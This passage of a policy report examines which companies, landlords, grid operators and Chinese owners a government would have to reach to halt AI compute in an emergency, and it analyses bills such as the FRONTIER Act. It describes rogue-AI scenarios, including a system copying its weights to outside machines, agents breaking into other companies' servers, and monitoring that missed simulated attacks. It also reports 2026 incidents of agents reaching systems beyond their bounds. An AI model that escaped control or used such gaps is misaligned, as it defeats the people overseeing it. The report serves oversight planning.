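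Neither bill was close to becoming law at the start of December 2026. Lieu's was still in the Homeland Security Committee, and Broadband Breakfast reported that he wanted to pass it before the current Congress ends in January. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) noted that Trahan was instead rewriting the bill and might proceed without him. The changes listed in the roundup concern state laws, incident reporting and audits, not emergency orders. Any bill that does not pass before January lapses, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a House with a new Democratic majority.

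### The White House accord and the chip owners

The White House chose a similar group of companies for its voluntary AI accord of 29 September 2026. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) names the six signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceXAI). They include all five developers in Epoch's estimates, with Google signing for DeepMind. The sixth, Nvidia, makes most of the world's AI chips but does not control the ones it has sold.

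Of the seven largest chip owners, only Google, Meta and SpaceXAI signed the accord. They own about 39 percent of the world's AI compute. The other four, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave, own about another 39 percent. If officials called only the signatories in an emergency, they could reach every leading developer but would miss most of the companies that rent chips to OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials would need those companies if either developer refused to act or lost control of its systems.

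### What a developer cannot stop

A developer cannot directly stop the copies of its models that cloud companies run for their own customers, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models. Epoch AI estimates that counting these copies would add about a quarter to Anthropic's compute and at most half to OpenAI's.

A developer cannot withdraw a model's weights once it has released them openly. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can change the model and run it on any suitable chips. An order under the FRONTIER Act could legally cover the changed versions, but officials would still have to find the people running them.

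A system that copied its own weights to machines outside the company would be just as far out of its developer's reach. It would no longer need the developer's chips or interface, and canceling its credentials would not stop it. The AI Kill Switch Act treats an AI system's unauthorized access to its own weights as a loss of control, and the FRONTIER Act counts theft of weights as a critical safety incident. But the emergency powers in both bills depend on finding a company to order. A small cloud company that unknowingly hosted a stolen copy would earn too little from the model to meet the AI Kill Switch Act's revenue test, and it would not be knowingly helping the developer, as the FRONTIER Act requires.

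Supporters of calling the developers first can reply that most dangerous systems would start on computing capacity their developers rent, because new models run there before anyone else can use them. As long as the weights stay there, an agent that has broken into another company's servers still needs the developer's chips for each new step. The developer could therefore stop the agent without knowing which servers it had entered, although any ordinary software it had left behind might keep running.

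Three incidents in 2026 fit this argument. The Hugging Face breach began in an internal evaluation at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The company's tests before deployment had not caught these failures, and it paused access to the model. The September incident involved a research model. The reports describe agents reaching the internet or other organizations' systems, but no models running copies of themselves there.

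But all three incidents come from one company, which was monitoring its own systems. A rogue copy of an open model on a small cloud might go undetected, so these incidents cannot show what share of dangerous systems would start at a leading developer. They are better evidence that such systems can start there, and that a developer can stop its own jobs when it notices a problem.

It is uncertain whether the developer would notice in time. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but it made that judgment with hindsight. Axios reported that Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring failed all ten times on half of the attacks and succeeded all ten times on only eight. If an undetected system had copied its weights elsewhere before anyone called the developer, the developer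 could stop the original, but only the owners of the other machines could stop the copies.

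## The view that smaller clouds, former crypto miners and landlords must be reached too

An AI system that copies itself out of its developer's machines may run on chips owned by a company outside the short lists of large owners and leading developers. Those lists leave out many smaller cloud companies, which may own chips that no larger company controls. They also leave out the landlords, including former bitcoin miners, whose buildings hold a good part of the large owners' chips. Landlords are mostly a backup in case a chip owner doesn't act.

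### Who owns the rest

Epoch AI estimates that companies other than the hyperscalers, SpaceXAI and CoreWeave own roughly a quarter of all Nvidia compute. That is about 3.4 million H100 equivalents, or 17 percent of the world's AI compute. Neoclouds may own most of it, but Epoch knows of no full breakdown. Other owners include companies, such as Tesla, that train models for their own products.

Much of this compute is not in the United States. Epoch believes neoclouds outside the United States own many of the "sovereign AI" projects that accounted for 15 percent of Nvidia's 2025 data center revenue. If about two thirds of Nvidia's 13 million H100e dates from 2025, these projects hold around 1.3 million. Epoch also estimates that smugglers took between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e to mainland China in 2024 and 2025, mostly through server assemblers and smaller Asian clouds. Subtracting both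 amounts leaves between 0.5 and 1.8 million H100e in the United States, or roughly 3 to 13 percent of American compute. This result still includes compute held by private buyers in other countries, which makes it too high, but any overlap between the two deductions is subtracted twice, which makes it too low.

The number of companies that own that remainder is harder to estimate, but CoreWeave's claim to have more compute than the next 15 neoclouds combined implies a minimum. If the claim is right, the smallest of those 15 has at most a fifteenth of CoreWeave's compute, or 57,000 H100e, and so does every smaller neocloud. If the American remainder is 1.8 million H100e, and Tesla has 120,000 of it and neoclouds the rest, then at least 31 owners share it. If the remainder is only 0.5 million, a handful of companies could hold nearly all of it.

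One industry analyst Epoch cites puts the smaller companies Lambda, Crusoe and Nebius in the same class as CoreWeave. Neoclouds often announce megawatts under contract, which can be years before the chips are running, so their announcements are a poor guide to which companies a government should call today.

Fluidstack, an AI cloud company that builds and runs clusters, has the most informative contracts of any neocloud. According to Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025), it leased more than 360 megawatts at Lake Mariner, a data center campus in western New York. Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf Expands Data Center Partnership with Fluidstack* describes another 168 megawatts in Abernathy, Texas. Based on Epoch's estimate of compute per megawatt at Abilene, the two sites would hold 460,000 to 650,000 H100e when full. That is about as much as SpaceXAI, the smallest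 of the seven large owners, had at the end of 2025.

In Epoch AI's data on the growth of the largest AI data centers, which cover more than 50 sites, Fluidstack is the only named chip owner outside the seven with compute running at an American site. SoftBank appears as the owner of two Stargate sites, in Ohio and Texas, but Epoch shows no compute at either yet. Small owners therefore seem to matter little if a government wants to stop only frontier-scale clusters, but they matter a good deal if it has to stop small ones too.

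The same data give a better argument for calling landlords. For five American sites, Epoch names only the landlord (QTS, Vantage, STACK, Stream or EdgeCore), not the chip owner or user. Four of the sites are small or still empty. The fifth, the QTS campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, had no compute in May 2026, but Epoch expected it to reach about 990,000 H100e by mid-November, nearly as much as Abilene. A company large enough to fill it is probably one of the hyperscalers, but in an emergency, officials without better information would have to call QTS to find out who it is.

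Small cloud companies may also respond more slowly than large ones. A hyperscaler has security staff on duty all night and lawyers who are used to government orders. A company with a few dozen employees may have one engineer on call, who may reasonably suspect that a stranger demanding an immediate shutdown is a fraudster.

But large companies rent some of the small clouds' chips. IREN, a former bitcoin miner, and Nebius both signed contracts in 2025 to supply Microsoft, so Microsoft could stop its own work on their machines without their help. A government therefore does not need to reach every small cloud that owns chips separately.

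### Government machines

The US government has its own AI-capable computers, mainly at the Energy Department's national laboratories. The best known are El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore in California, Frontier at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Aurora at Argonne in Illinois. The department owns the laboratories, but contractors run them. Lawrence Livermore National Security runs Lawrence Livermore, UT-Battelle runs Oak Ridge and UChicago Argonne runs Argonne.

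These machines are small by the standards of commercial AI. El Capitan has about 44,000 AMD chips, each with roughly the same peak 8-bit speed as an H100, so it is less than half the threshold for a frontier-scale cluster. The government could reach them more easily than any private cluster, since the Energy Department can instruct its own contractors. The laboratories add one actor to a halt, or three if officials call the operators directly.

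It may be less clear who controls newer machines. In October 2025 the Energy Department and Nvidia announced Solstice, a planned system at Argonne with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, equal to about 250,000 H100e. Oracle is a partner in the project. Officials would need to know in advance whether Argonne or Oracle could switch the system off.

### How a bitcoin mine becomes an AI data center

A bitcoin mine is a building full of machines that repeat one calculation. They cannot run AI models, so a company that only mines has nothing a rogue AI system could use. AI companies want a miner's connection to the power grid, since a new one of that size can take years to get.

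The miner usually signs a customer first, because lenders want to see a long lease before they finance construction. If the customer is a young company with weak credit, a stronger one may guarantee the rent, as Google did for Fluidstack at Lake Mariner. The miner then clears out its old halls or builds new ones beside them, and adds liquid cooling, fast data links and backup power. The customer installs its chips and starts paying rent as each hall is ready.

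TeraWulf (2026), which owns Lake Mariner, expects construction there to cost $8 million to $10 million per megawatt of computing equipment. By Epoch's figures for power and price, one megawatt can power about 480 Nvidia B200 chips at $30,000 to $40,000 each, so the chips cost more than the building, at roughly $14 million to $19 million. That helps explain why most converted miners have become landlords whose customers supply the chips.

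Converting a crypto mine into an AI data center can make the site harder to stop from outside. Miners had little reason to pay for backup generators, because an outage of a few hours lost them only those hours' income. AI customers expect the power to stay on. A utility could have stopped the mine by cutting its power, but the data center that replaces it may keep running on backup generators.

### Landlords and chip owners among the former miners

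The table covers four former miners that act as landlords, and its last column names any chip owners they would add to the count.

| Landlord | Capacity | Customers | New chip owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific | 485 MW rented out; 530 MW more from 2027 | CoreWeave; AMD and a neocloud | Possibly the neocloud |
| TeraWulf | 102 MW running and 336 MW under construction in New York; 401 MW in Kentucky from late 2027 | Fluidstack, Core42, Anthropic | Fluidstack, Core42 and possibly Anthropic |
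| Galaxy | Helios, Texas: about 160,000 H100e expected by mid-2026 | CoreWeave | None |
| Hut 8 | River Bend, Louisiana: 300 MW planned | Fluidstack | None beyond Fluidstack |

Core Scientific earned 92 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 from renting space to AI companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *Core Scientific's AI Business Now Accounts For 92% Of Its Total Revenue* (2026), and it expects to finish leaving bitcoin mining by the end of the year. MarketBeat's *What Core Scientific (CORZ) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* reports that the company was renting out 485 megawatts on five campuses, all of it to CoreWeave. That is more than a quarter of the roughly 1,700 megawatts CoreWeave expected to have by the end of 2026. If CoreWeave refused a halt order, one call to Core Scientific could still stop that part of its fleet.

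Core Scientific's next project may add another chip owner. NewsBreak's *Core Scientific Q3 Colocation Revenue Reaches $215.4 Million* (2026) says the 530-megawatt program involves the chipmaker AMD and a neocloud that relies on AMD's credit. The first halls are due in the first half of 2027. If the neocloud buys the chips, officials would have another company to contact. AMD's backing would give AMD influence over the neocloud, but not necessarily the ability to shut the chips down.

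TeraWulf has brought in the most new companies. Its Kentucky lease is unusual because Anthropic signed it directly, rather than through a cloud company. TeraWulf (2026) valued the lease at about $19 billion over 20 years. If Anthropic also owns the chips there, a government that has already contacted it as a developer will not need to reach anyone else for that site.

Information about landlords goes out of date quickly. TeraWulf held 50.1 percent of the Abernathy joint venture, but agreed to sell its stake in the summer of 2026 and completed the sale in the third quarter. After that, an official using a list from the spring would call the wrong landlord, though the tenant, Fluidstack, had not changed.

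According to Blockspace's *Hut 8 Q3 earnings*, Hut 8 was developing four sites in 2025 and had named only one, River Bend. Fluidstack became River Bend's tenant at the end of 2025, again with Google guaranteeing the rent. Applied Digital, which once housed other companies' mining machines, has leased buildings in North Dakota to CoreWeave. Cipher has signed leases with Amazon and Fluidstack. Each of these landlords could cut power to its tenants' machines, but officials would already know from other sources who owns the chips.

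IREN is the clear exception because it buys its own GPUs and rents them to customers, so it belongs on a list of chip owners. Only IREN could stop all its customers' work at once.

MARA, another large miner, had hardly begun to convert to AI hosting. 24/7 Wall St.'s *MARA Holdings Q3 2026* (2026) reports that management thinks two data center leases could slip into 2027. An emergency halt does not need to reach MARA until the company has an AI tenant.

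### Lake Mariner

Lake Mariner has a landlord, two tenants, at least one AI developer and a guarantor. TeraWulf owns and runs the campus. According to Epoch's data, Fluidstack owns the chips, and Anthropic and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, use them.

That record probably leaves out a chip owner. Parameter reports that Core42, a G42 company, leases 60 megawatts of working capacity at the site. Parameter is not a strong source, but the figure fits TeraWulf's numbers. The campus had 102 megawatts running at the end of September 2026, so if Core42 had 60, Fluidstack had about 42. Core42 rents space in the building, which suggests that it brought its own chips. If so, Fluidstack could have stopped less than half of the site.

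The site's size is also uncertain. Epoch expected Lake Mariner to reach about 270,000 H100e by the end of October 2026. But at Abilene's ratios of power to compute, 102 megawatts would support only about 90,000 to 125,000 H100e, and the next building was still due to open in stages during the fourth quarter. Lake Mariner was therefore probably close to the threshold for a frontier-scale cluster, not well above it.

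TeraWulf is the only party that can physically stop everything at Lake Mariner. It can disconnect each hall from the grid, shut off the backup generators and cut the data links. A utility could do only the first. Fluidstack can power down its own servers or end Anthropic's access to them, and Core42 can do the same in its halls. Anthropic can end its own jobs but not G42's.

A data center lease normally obliges the landlord to keep the power on, so TeraWulf would risk a lawsuit if it switched off a paying tenant without a legal order. TeraWulf earned $63 million from its AI leases in the third quarter, or about $0.7 million a day, so a government could easily promise to cover several days of lost rent. The tenants' own losses would be much larger, and TeraWulf would want protection against claims for those too.

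Google has a financial stake in Lake Mariner but no control over whether it runs. It guarantees $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's rent, nearly half of the $6.7 billion due over the first ten years. Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements with Fluidstack* says that Google also received warrants, which are rights to buy shares, for about 14 percent of TeraWulf. Neither would let Google forbid a shutdown, because the guarantee only requires it to pay if Fluidstack does not, and the warrants carry no vote until Google turns them into shares. Google could pressure both companies, but officials would not need its consent.

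The lenders are in a similar position. They can usually seize rents or replace the management after a default, but that takes weeks. More realistically, they could block preparations for a halt. Under loan agreements for a project like this, a landlord commonly needs the lenders' approval to change an important lease, and often a guarantor's approval too. TeraWulf and Fluidstack might therefore need signatures from the banks and Google before adding a clause that allows an emergency shutdown.

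A long halt could give lenders more reason to worry. The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf’s AI Leasing Revenue Reaches 71% as Data Center Shift Accelerates* reports TeraWulf's warning to investors that guarantees such as Google's generally take effect only once a lease begins, and that long delays may let a customer withdraw. Finishing one building in July 2026 put $600 million of Google's support into effect. Switching off finished halls for three days would not threaten such guarantees, but an order that also stopped construction for months might.

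At this site, officials could call the landlord instead of the two chip owners, Fluidstack and Core42. That would save a call only until the Abernathy site is running. Covering both campuses would then take two calls either way, to Fluidstack and Core42 or to this site's landlord and Abernathy's new one.

### Helios

Helios, in West Texas, was a bitcoin mine before Galaxy, a digital-asset company, converted it. Galaxy is the landlord, and according to Epoch's data, CoreWeave owns the chips and Microsoft uses them. Epoch expected the site to have about 160,000 H100e by the end of June 2026 and 480,000 at the start of 2028.

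Galaxy, CoreWeave or Microsoft could probably stop the site's computing alone, because Galaxy controls the building's power, CoreWeave controls the machines and Microsoft controls the jobs they run. Microsoft is the least certain to succeed, because it would need to be renting every chip on the site and its software would need to still be in control. If a rogue system had broken into the underlying software, which CoreWeave manages, some computing might continue after Microsoft cancelled its jobs.

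CoreWeave's route has a similar weakness. It would normally shut machines down over a management network, which a capable intruder might also have taken over. Galaxy could then send someone to open the breakers, which neither of the others could do from a distance. The risk of a compromised management network is a stronger reason to have a landlord's phone number than the possibility that CoreWeave would refuse. Opening the breakers works only if the building's own controls are separate from the network the intruder has entered, or if staff can operate the equipment by hand.

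CoreWeave has also borrowed heavily against its chips and customer contracts. Its lenders would care about a halt if Microsoft stopped paying, but they do not operate the machines, so they could not keep them on. Since Microsoft and CoreWeave are both among the seven largest owners, Helios does not increase the number of actors a halt must reach.

### Stargate Abilene

At Abilene, Crusoe built the campus and runs the buildings that house Oracle's chips, which OpenAI uses. Blue Owl, an investment company, provided much of the money for the buildings. Epoch estimates that about half of the site's roughly one million H100e were in place by May 2026.

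OpenAI can stop its own jobs without asking anyone, as its September pause showed. Oracle can cut OpenAI off or power down the machines. Crusoe can shut off the power and the generators, but under a lease with Oracle it would have the same legal worries as TeraWulf. Because one developer uses the whole campus, reaching any one of the three should be enough if that company cooperates and its controls still work. Blue Owl, an outside investor, would share in any loss but cannot shut down the machines.

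According to Epoch, Crusoe is building an expansion next to the campus, where Microsoft will own and use the chips. It could reach 740,000 H100e in September 2027 and 1.5 million in November. Oracle and Microsoft could each stop only its own chips. Crusoe could stop both companies' chips, about 2.5 million H100e in all, which is more than Meta owned worldwide at the end of 2025.

A landlord can therefore shut down more computing power than most chip owners can. If that expansion goes to plan, Crusoe would be worth contacting early, though a government that had already reached Oracle and Microsoft would not strictly need to. Crusoe also rents out its own chips, so a complete list of chip owners would include it anyway.

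### One call to the grid operator

A halt carried out through the power grid would not require knowing who owns the chips at each site. In most of Texas a single operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), tells local utilities when to cut customers off. Nine Texas sites in Epoch's data, including Abilene and Helios, were due to have a combined total of about 1.9 million H100e by November 2026. Their chips belong to Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, CoreWeave and at least one unnamed owner. One instruction to ERCOT could in principle replace calls to all these owners.

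Texas already has part of the mechanism that a halt would need. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, a 2025 law on large electricity users, requires utilities to have a way to disconnect certain large customers when the grid runs short of power, with the equipment in place before the customer connects. The utility must confer with the customer "to the extent feasible" but does not need its permission.

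The law grew out of concerns about fairness as much as engineering. Travis Kavulla of NRG, a power company, told Utility Dive that it could prevent a repeat of what happened during the February 2021 winter storm, when millions of households lost power while nearby industrial sites kept running. The law's drafters had an electricity shortage in mind, which limits what it can do in an AI emergency.

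Utilities may use the compulsory disconnection only during "firm load shed", the planned blackouts that ERCOT orders when demand exceeds supply. A rogue AI system would not meet that condition unless it also endangered the grid. Colgan and colleagues conclude that no federal or state official could lawfully cut the power fast enough, and that would still be true in Texas. The law would make a new power easier to use, though. Legislators would have to add a reason for disconnecting data centers, but they would not have to pay for new switches at the covered sites or write the procedure from scratch.

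The law also provides for a service that pays large users to reduce demand. It would help little in an emergency halt because participation is voluntary and ERCOT must give at least 24 hours' notice.

Many sites may also lack the switches, because the compulsory rule covers only customers that connect after 31 December 2025. The clause applies to those that connect at transmission voltage, the high voltage of long-distance lines, and sets no minimum size, although Utility Dive describes it as a rule for users of 75 megawatts or more. Six of the nine Texas sites already had chips running by the end of 2025. Converted mines may be exempt too. Their old grid connections attracted AI companies, and a connection made for mining would predate the cutoff unless regulators treated a new tenant or an expansion as a new connection.

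Even a site with a switch may keep running on backup generators. The law has a separate rule for new users of 75 megawatts or more whose backup generators can meet at least half of their demand. In a shortage, after ERCOT has used nearly all of its other options, it can have the utility require such a customer to "either deploy the customer's on-site backup generating facilities or curtail load". Running the generators relieves the grid as well as switching off the chips would, but it doesn't achieve a halt because the AI system keeps its power until the fuel runs out.

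Under that rule, these customers must also tell their utility about their backup generators, and the utility must pass the information to ERCOT. ERCOT will then know which new data centers would keep running if disconnected from the grid, and officials could call those owners or landlords first. The law does not require the names of the companies that own or use the chips, so the information would be more useful for locating the building than for identifying whom to call.

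Permanent power plants at data centers make it harder to halt computing by cutting grid power than diesel backup does, because a gas plant with a pipeline can run for as long as its operator wants. In Texas, Pillsbury notes, regulators may require a new data center that connects directly to an existing power plant to cut its demand when the grid is under stress. A site that has its own new plant and never connects to the grid would have no utility to disconnect it.

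Landlords are moving in this direction too. TeraWulf has agreed to buy the Morgantown generating station in Maryland, which can produce about 210 megawatts, and may add a data center there by 2030. At a site like that, the landlord and the power supplier would be the same company.

The grid route also depends on where the chips are. ERCOT does not cover Lake Mariner or the planned sites in Kentucky, so a government would need a similar arrangement with each of the other grid operators. Even where the equipment exists, an operator could not safely disconnect every data center at once. The 1.9 million H100e in Texas would draw roughly 1,500 megawatts or more, and losing that much demand suddenly raises the grid's frequency, which can force power plants offline and cause a blackout. ERCOT would probably disconnect the sites in stages, which could still take far less time than finding the right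 executive at each company.

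## Who owns AI compute in China

The American lists of chip owners have no Chinese equivalent. The likely owners fall into five groups: private internet platforms (ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu), the cloud business of the equipment maker Huawei, three state-owned telecom carriers (China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom), computing centers that local governments support, and model developers such as DeepSeek. Analysts have reasonable estimates of China's total compute, but they are much less certain how it is divided among these groups, and a halt could have to reach eight owners or several hundred.

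### How much compute there is to divide

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips that China obtained by each route.

| Route | H100e | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |

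The total is about 2.8 million H100e. A second person at ChinaTalk independently estimated it from the compute needed to train and serve China's models, and got nearly the same number. Even so, ChinaTalk is confident only that the total is right to within a factor of ten.

The chips abroad, in the last row, are mostly relevant to a different list of actors to contact. The largest uncertainty in that row is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance, and a government that had called the large American owners would already have reached Oracle. Without that row, China has about 1.8 million H100e on the mainland. Epoch AI has a higher estimate for smuggled chips, 660,000 H100e, which would raise the mainland total to about 2 million, roughly twice the compute at the Abilene campus in Texas.

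### Why the American method fails

Epoch's method for American companies, which combines Nvidia's sales, analysts' estimates and capital spending, works poorly in China.

Epoch AI estimates how many Nvidia and Huawei chips are in China, but not how many each company owns. It puts the stock from Nvidia's official sales at about 400,000 H100e, based on the revenue Nvidia reported from chips designed for the Chinese market. It names ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent among the companies that placed large orders, without giving their sizes. For Huawei's Ascend chips, it assigns all of them to Chinese customers as a group and leaves a breakdown for future work. It also assumes that Huawei sold every chip it made, which it acknowledges may be wrong. Epoch AI's ownership data leave out China's other chip makers, whose chips ChinaTalk puts at about 204,000 H100e, nearly a quarter of domestic production.

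Capital spending is a poor check on how much compute Chinese companies own, because they cannot freely buy the best chips. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a vendor's blog post, cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that Chinese internet companies would invest $70 billion in data centers in 2026, about what Meta alone spent on all capital projects in 2025. The same money can buy very different amounts of compute, depending on the chips. Epoch estimates that Alibaba's Zhangbei site and Huawei's Horinger site each cost $6.4 billion, yet Horinger has two and a half times as much compute. At Zhangbei's cost per unit of compute, $70 billion would buy the equivalent of 350,000 H100s, and at Horinger's it would buy almost 890,000. Some of the money also goes to data centers abroad. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, Beijing has told technology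 companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations.

Annual reports don't show how much AI compute each company owns either. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu report their spending but not their chips by type, and ByteDance is private and doesn't have to publish accounts.

Shipment data are more detailed, but they show who sold the chips rather than who owns them. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* summarizes 2025 figures from the market research firm IDC. Of about 4 million accelerator cards shipped in China, Nvidia supplied 2.2 million, Huawei 812,000 and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head 265,000. Baidu's chip unit Kunlunxin and the independent chip maker Cambricon supplied 116,000 each. A Huawei card could have gone to any of the five groups, including Huawei's own cloud.

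The number of cards is also a misleading measure of compute. ChinaTalk's figures imply that Nvidia's H20, the main chip it sold in China, equals 0.15 of an H100, while Huawei's Ascend 910B equals 0.34 and its 910C equals 0.77. If all of Nvidia's cards were H20s, they would total 330,000 H100e. Huawei's would total between 270,000 and 620,000, depending on the mix of 910Bs and 910Cs, so Huawei may have supplied more compute with little more than a third as many cards. IDC's count of Nvidia cards is also hard to reconcile with ChinaTalk's figure of only 1.5 million H20s sold before Washington restricted them in April 2025. IDC may be including weaker cards, or cards that reached China by other routes.

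China's government publishes national compute totals in EFLOPS (billions of billions of operations per second). The industry ministry's April 2026 figure was 1,882 EFLOPS, according to The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*. An H100 delivers about 0.002 EFLOPS for 8-bit operations and half that for 16-bit ones, so the ministry's total equals 0.95 million H100e if it counts 8-bit operations and 1.9 million if it counts 16-bit ones. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, labels an earlier official total as 16-bit, which makes the larger number more likely.

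That larger number is close to the 2 million H100e estimated by counting chips. The match is encouraging but could be a coincidence, because it is unclear which old chips the ministry includes or whether it counts smuggled ones. A national total of old and new chips also cannot show who owns them.

### A rough division among the five groups

Legally imported and Chinese-made chips total about 1.36 million H100e. The table divides this stock using assumptions about who bought each type of chip. The ranges are rough estimates, not published figures, and exclude smuggled chips.

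| Group | Assumed holdings | H100e | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private platforms | 50–90% of legal imports, 50–100% of T-Head and Kunlunxin chips, up to 20% of Huawei's chips | 280,000–650,000 | 20–48% |
| Huawei's cloud | 10–40% of Huawei's chips | 70,000–280,000 | 5–21% |
| Three state carriers | 5–20% of the stock | 70,000–270,000 | 5–20% |
| Local-government centers | 15–50% of Huawei's chips, 25–100% of smaller makers' chips | 130,000–460,000 | 10–34% |
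| Model developers | up to 100,000 H100e | 0–100,000 | 0–7% |

Universities, banks, carmakers and other companies own the rest. The upper ends of the ranges add up to 130 percent, so they cannot all be right.

The private platforms probably own more than any other group, because they were large buyers while Nvidia could still sell to them. Alibaba's Zhangbei site alone has about 213,000 H20s, one in seven of those sold in China. The platforms' share of new chips may be falling. Quartz (2026) reports that Beijing has told its top technology companies, including Alibaba, to stop buying from Nvidia. Alibaba and Baidu can use chips they design themselves, but ByteDance and Tencent depend more on outside suppliers.

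Huawei sells its chips and also rents them out through its own cloud. Tom's Hardware's *China's GPU cloud consolidates around Baidu and Huawei* cites a consultancy's finding that Baidu and Huawei together have more than 70 percent of the market for cloud services on Chinese-designed chips. That figure excludes chips that companies keep for their own use. The Horinger site is a better guide. It holds about 81,000 H100e, which would be 12 percent of the roughly 700,000 H100e of Ascend chips that ChinaTalk counts. ChinaTalk's count is several months older than the Horinger figure, and Huawei has made more chips since, so the lower end of the range is set slightly below 12 percent.

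The best evidence on the carriers is *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025), an article in People's Posts and Telecommunications News, an official newspaper. It reports that China Mobile's scheduling platform managed 37.6 EFLOPS, which is 5 percent of the official national total of 748 EFLOPS at the time. China Mobile may not own all of this, since such platforms also direct work to other companies' machines. If the other two carriers each had as much, the three would hold 15 percent, but the article gives no comparable number for them. It mentions only that China Telecom's platform connects more than 350 "cloud pools", which could be of any size.

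Local-government centers overlap with the other groups. According to Tao, more than 30 cities are developing AI computing centers, with large technology companies and state-owned enterprises leading the work. A center named after a city may therefore belong to Huawei or a carrier. Tao adds that centers receiving government support must now use only Chinese chips, even if that means replacing foreign ones in projects already under way, so the table assigns these centers mainly chips from Huawei and the smaller makers. The foreign chips they remove may go to new owners who would not appear on any list.

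Model developers are the hardest group to estimate. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) traced the shareholders of five leading independent developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, StepFun, MiniMax and Zhipu), but it doesn't show how many chips they have. Tencent has invested in all five and Alibaba in three, though an investment doesn't bring control. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, holds 81.6 percent of its Chinese company, and Tencent and the other commercial investors in its June 2026 funding round reportedly took units without votes. Officials would therefore have to call DeepSeek itself rather than rely on a call to Tencent.

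DeepSeek could become a large chip owner. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, which relies on unnamed sources, describes a planned site of about one gigawatt in Ulanqab that could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. At Horinger's ratio of compute to power, a gigawatt would support around 480,000 H100e, six times Horinger's current compute. The upper limit of 100,000 H100e for all developers today is a guess.

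### Clusters with 10,000 or more accelerators

At the start of December 2026, no publicly known cluster in China had reached the frontier-scale threshold of 100,000 H100e. The largest, described in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, is a campus near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. Alibaba's main site is in Zhangbei county, about 200 kilometers northwest of Beijing, and Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* puts it at 32,000 H100e. Baidu disclosed a cluster of 30,000 Kunlun chips in April 2025. A year later, Alibaba and China Telecom opened a data center in southern China with 10,000 of Alibaba's Zhenwu chips (Joshi, 2026, *Alibaba and China Telecom Launch Data Center with 10,000 Zhenwu AI Chips*).

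| Cluster | Owner | Accelerators | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger | Huawei | 105,000–240,000 | 81,000 |
| Zhangbei | Alibaba | about 213,000 | 32,000 |
| Kunlun training cluster | Baidu | 30,000 | about 4,000 |
| Zhenwu cluster | Alibaba or China Telecom | 10,000 | about 1,500 |

The number of chips at Horinger depends on its mix of 910Bs and 910Cs. The H100e figures for the last two clusters use ChinaTalk's averages for Baidu's and Alibaba's chips, and may be too low if these clusters have newer chips.

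There are certainly more such clusters. People's Posts and Telecommunications News reports that the carriers have built some with up to 10,000 GPUs, but doesn't say how many. Quartz reports another, built with Ascend 910Cs, that went online in March 2026. The cards shipped in 2025 could have filled at most 400 clusters of 10,000, and the real number must be far lower because many cards go into small installations. The four clusters in the table have at most four owners, and officials would already call all of them for other reasons.

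American sites are much larger. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has 1.475 million H100e, so Horinger has about 5.5 percent as much. The five largest American sites together have about 4.9 million H100e, more than twice the estimated total for mainland China.

The gap comes from differences in the chips as well as in the size of the buildings. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch's site data, lists a CoreWeave data center in Dalton, Georgia, with almost exactly the same capacity in H100e as Zhangbei. Dalton uses 12,750 Nvidia B300 chips and 28 megawatts, while Zhangbei uses nearly 17 times as many chips and six times as much power.

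Zhangbei's H100e figure may understate its importance in an emergency. The H20 calculates slowly but has a lot of fast memory, and ChinaTalk calls it arguably better than an H100 for running trained models. If a rogue system were running many copies of itself without training anything, 213,000 H20s might be as useful to it as 200,000 H100s. By that measure Zhangbei would be a frontier-scale cluster, but a halt that used only the H100e threshold would leave it running.

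Huawei will probably be the first to pass the threshold on the usual measure. Epoch expects another building at Huawei's Horinger campus to open around 22 December 2026, which would bring the campus to 104,000 H100e. A frontier halt in China would then involve one known owner. But Epoch does not name the users at Horinger, so officials could not turn to Huawei's customers if Huawei refused. Epoch's database also covers mostly American sites, so it could be missing a large Chinese cluster.

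### Local centers with little work

Many local centers may have few chips or little use for the ones they have. Tao explains that the central government has endorsed building "moderately ahead of current demand" and local governments have used subsidies to speed up construction. A city could therefore open a center before it had customers.

Counts of AI data centers don't distinguish the busy ones from the rest. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives 60 "intelligent computing centers" for 2023. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) cites a government-linked Chinese research institute's count of more than 250 AI data centers by mid-2024, but that count includes centers that had only been announced. The number with working chips in mid-2024 was probably between the two figures.

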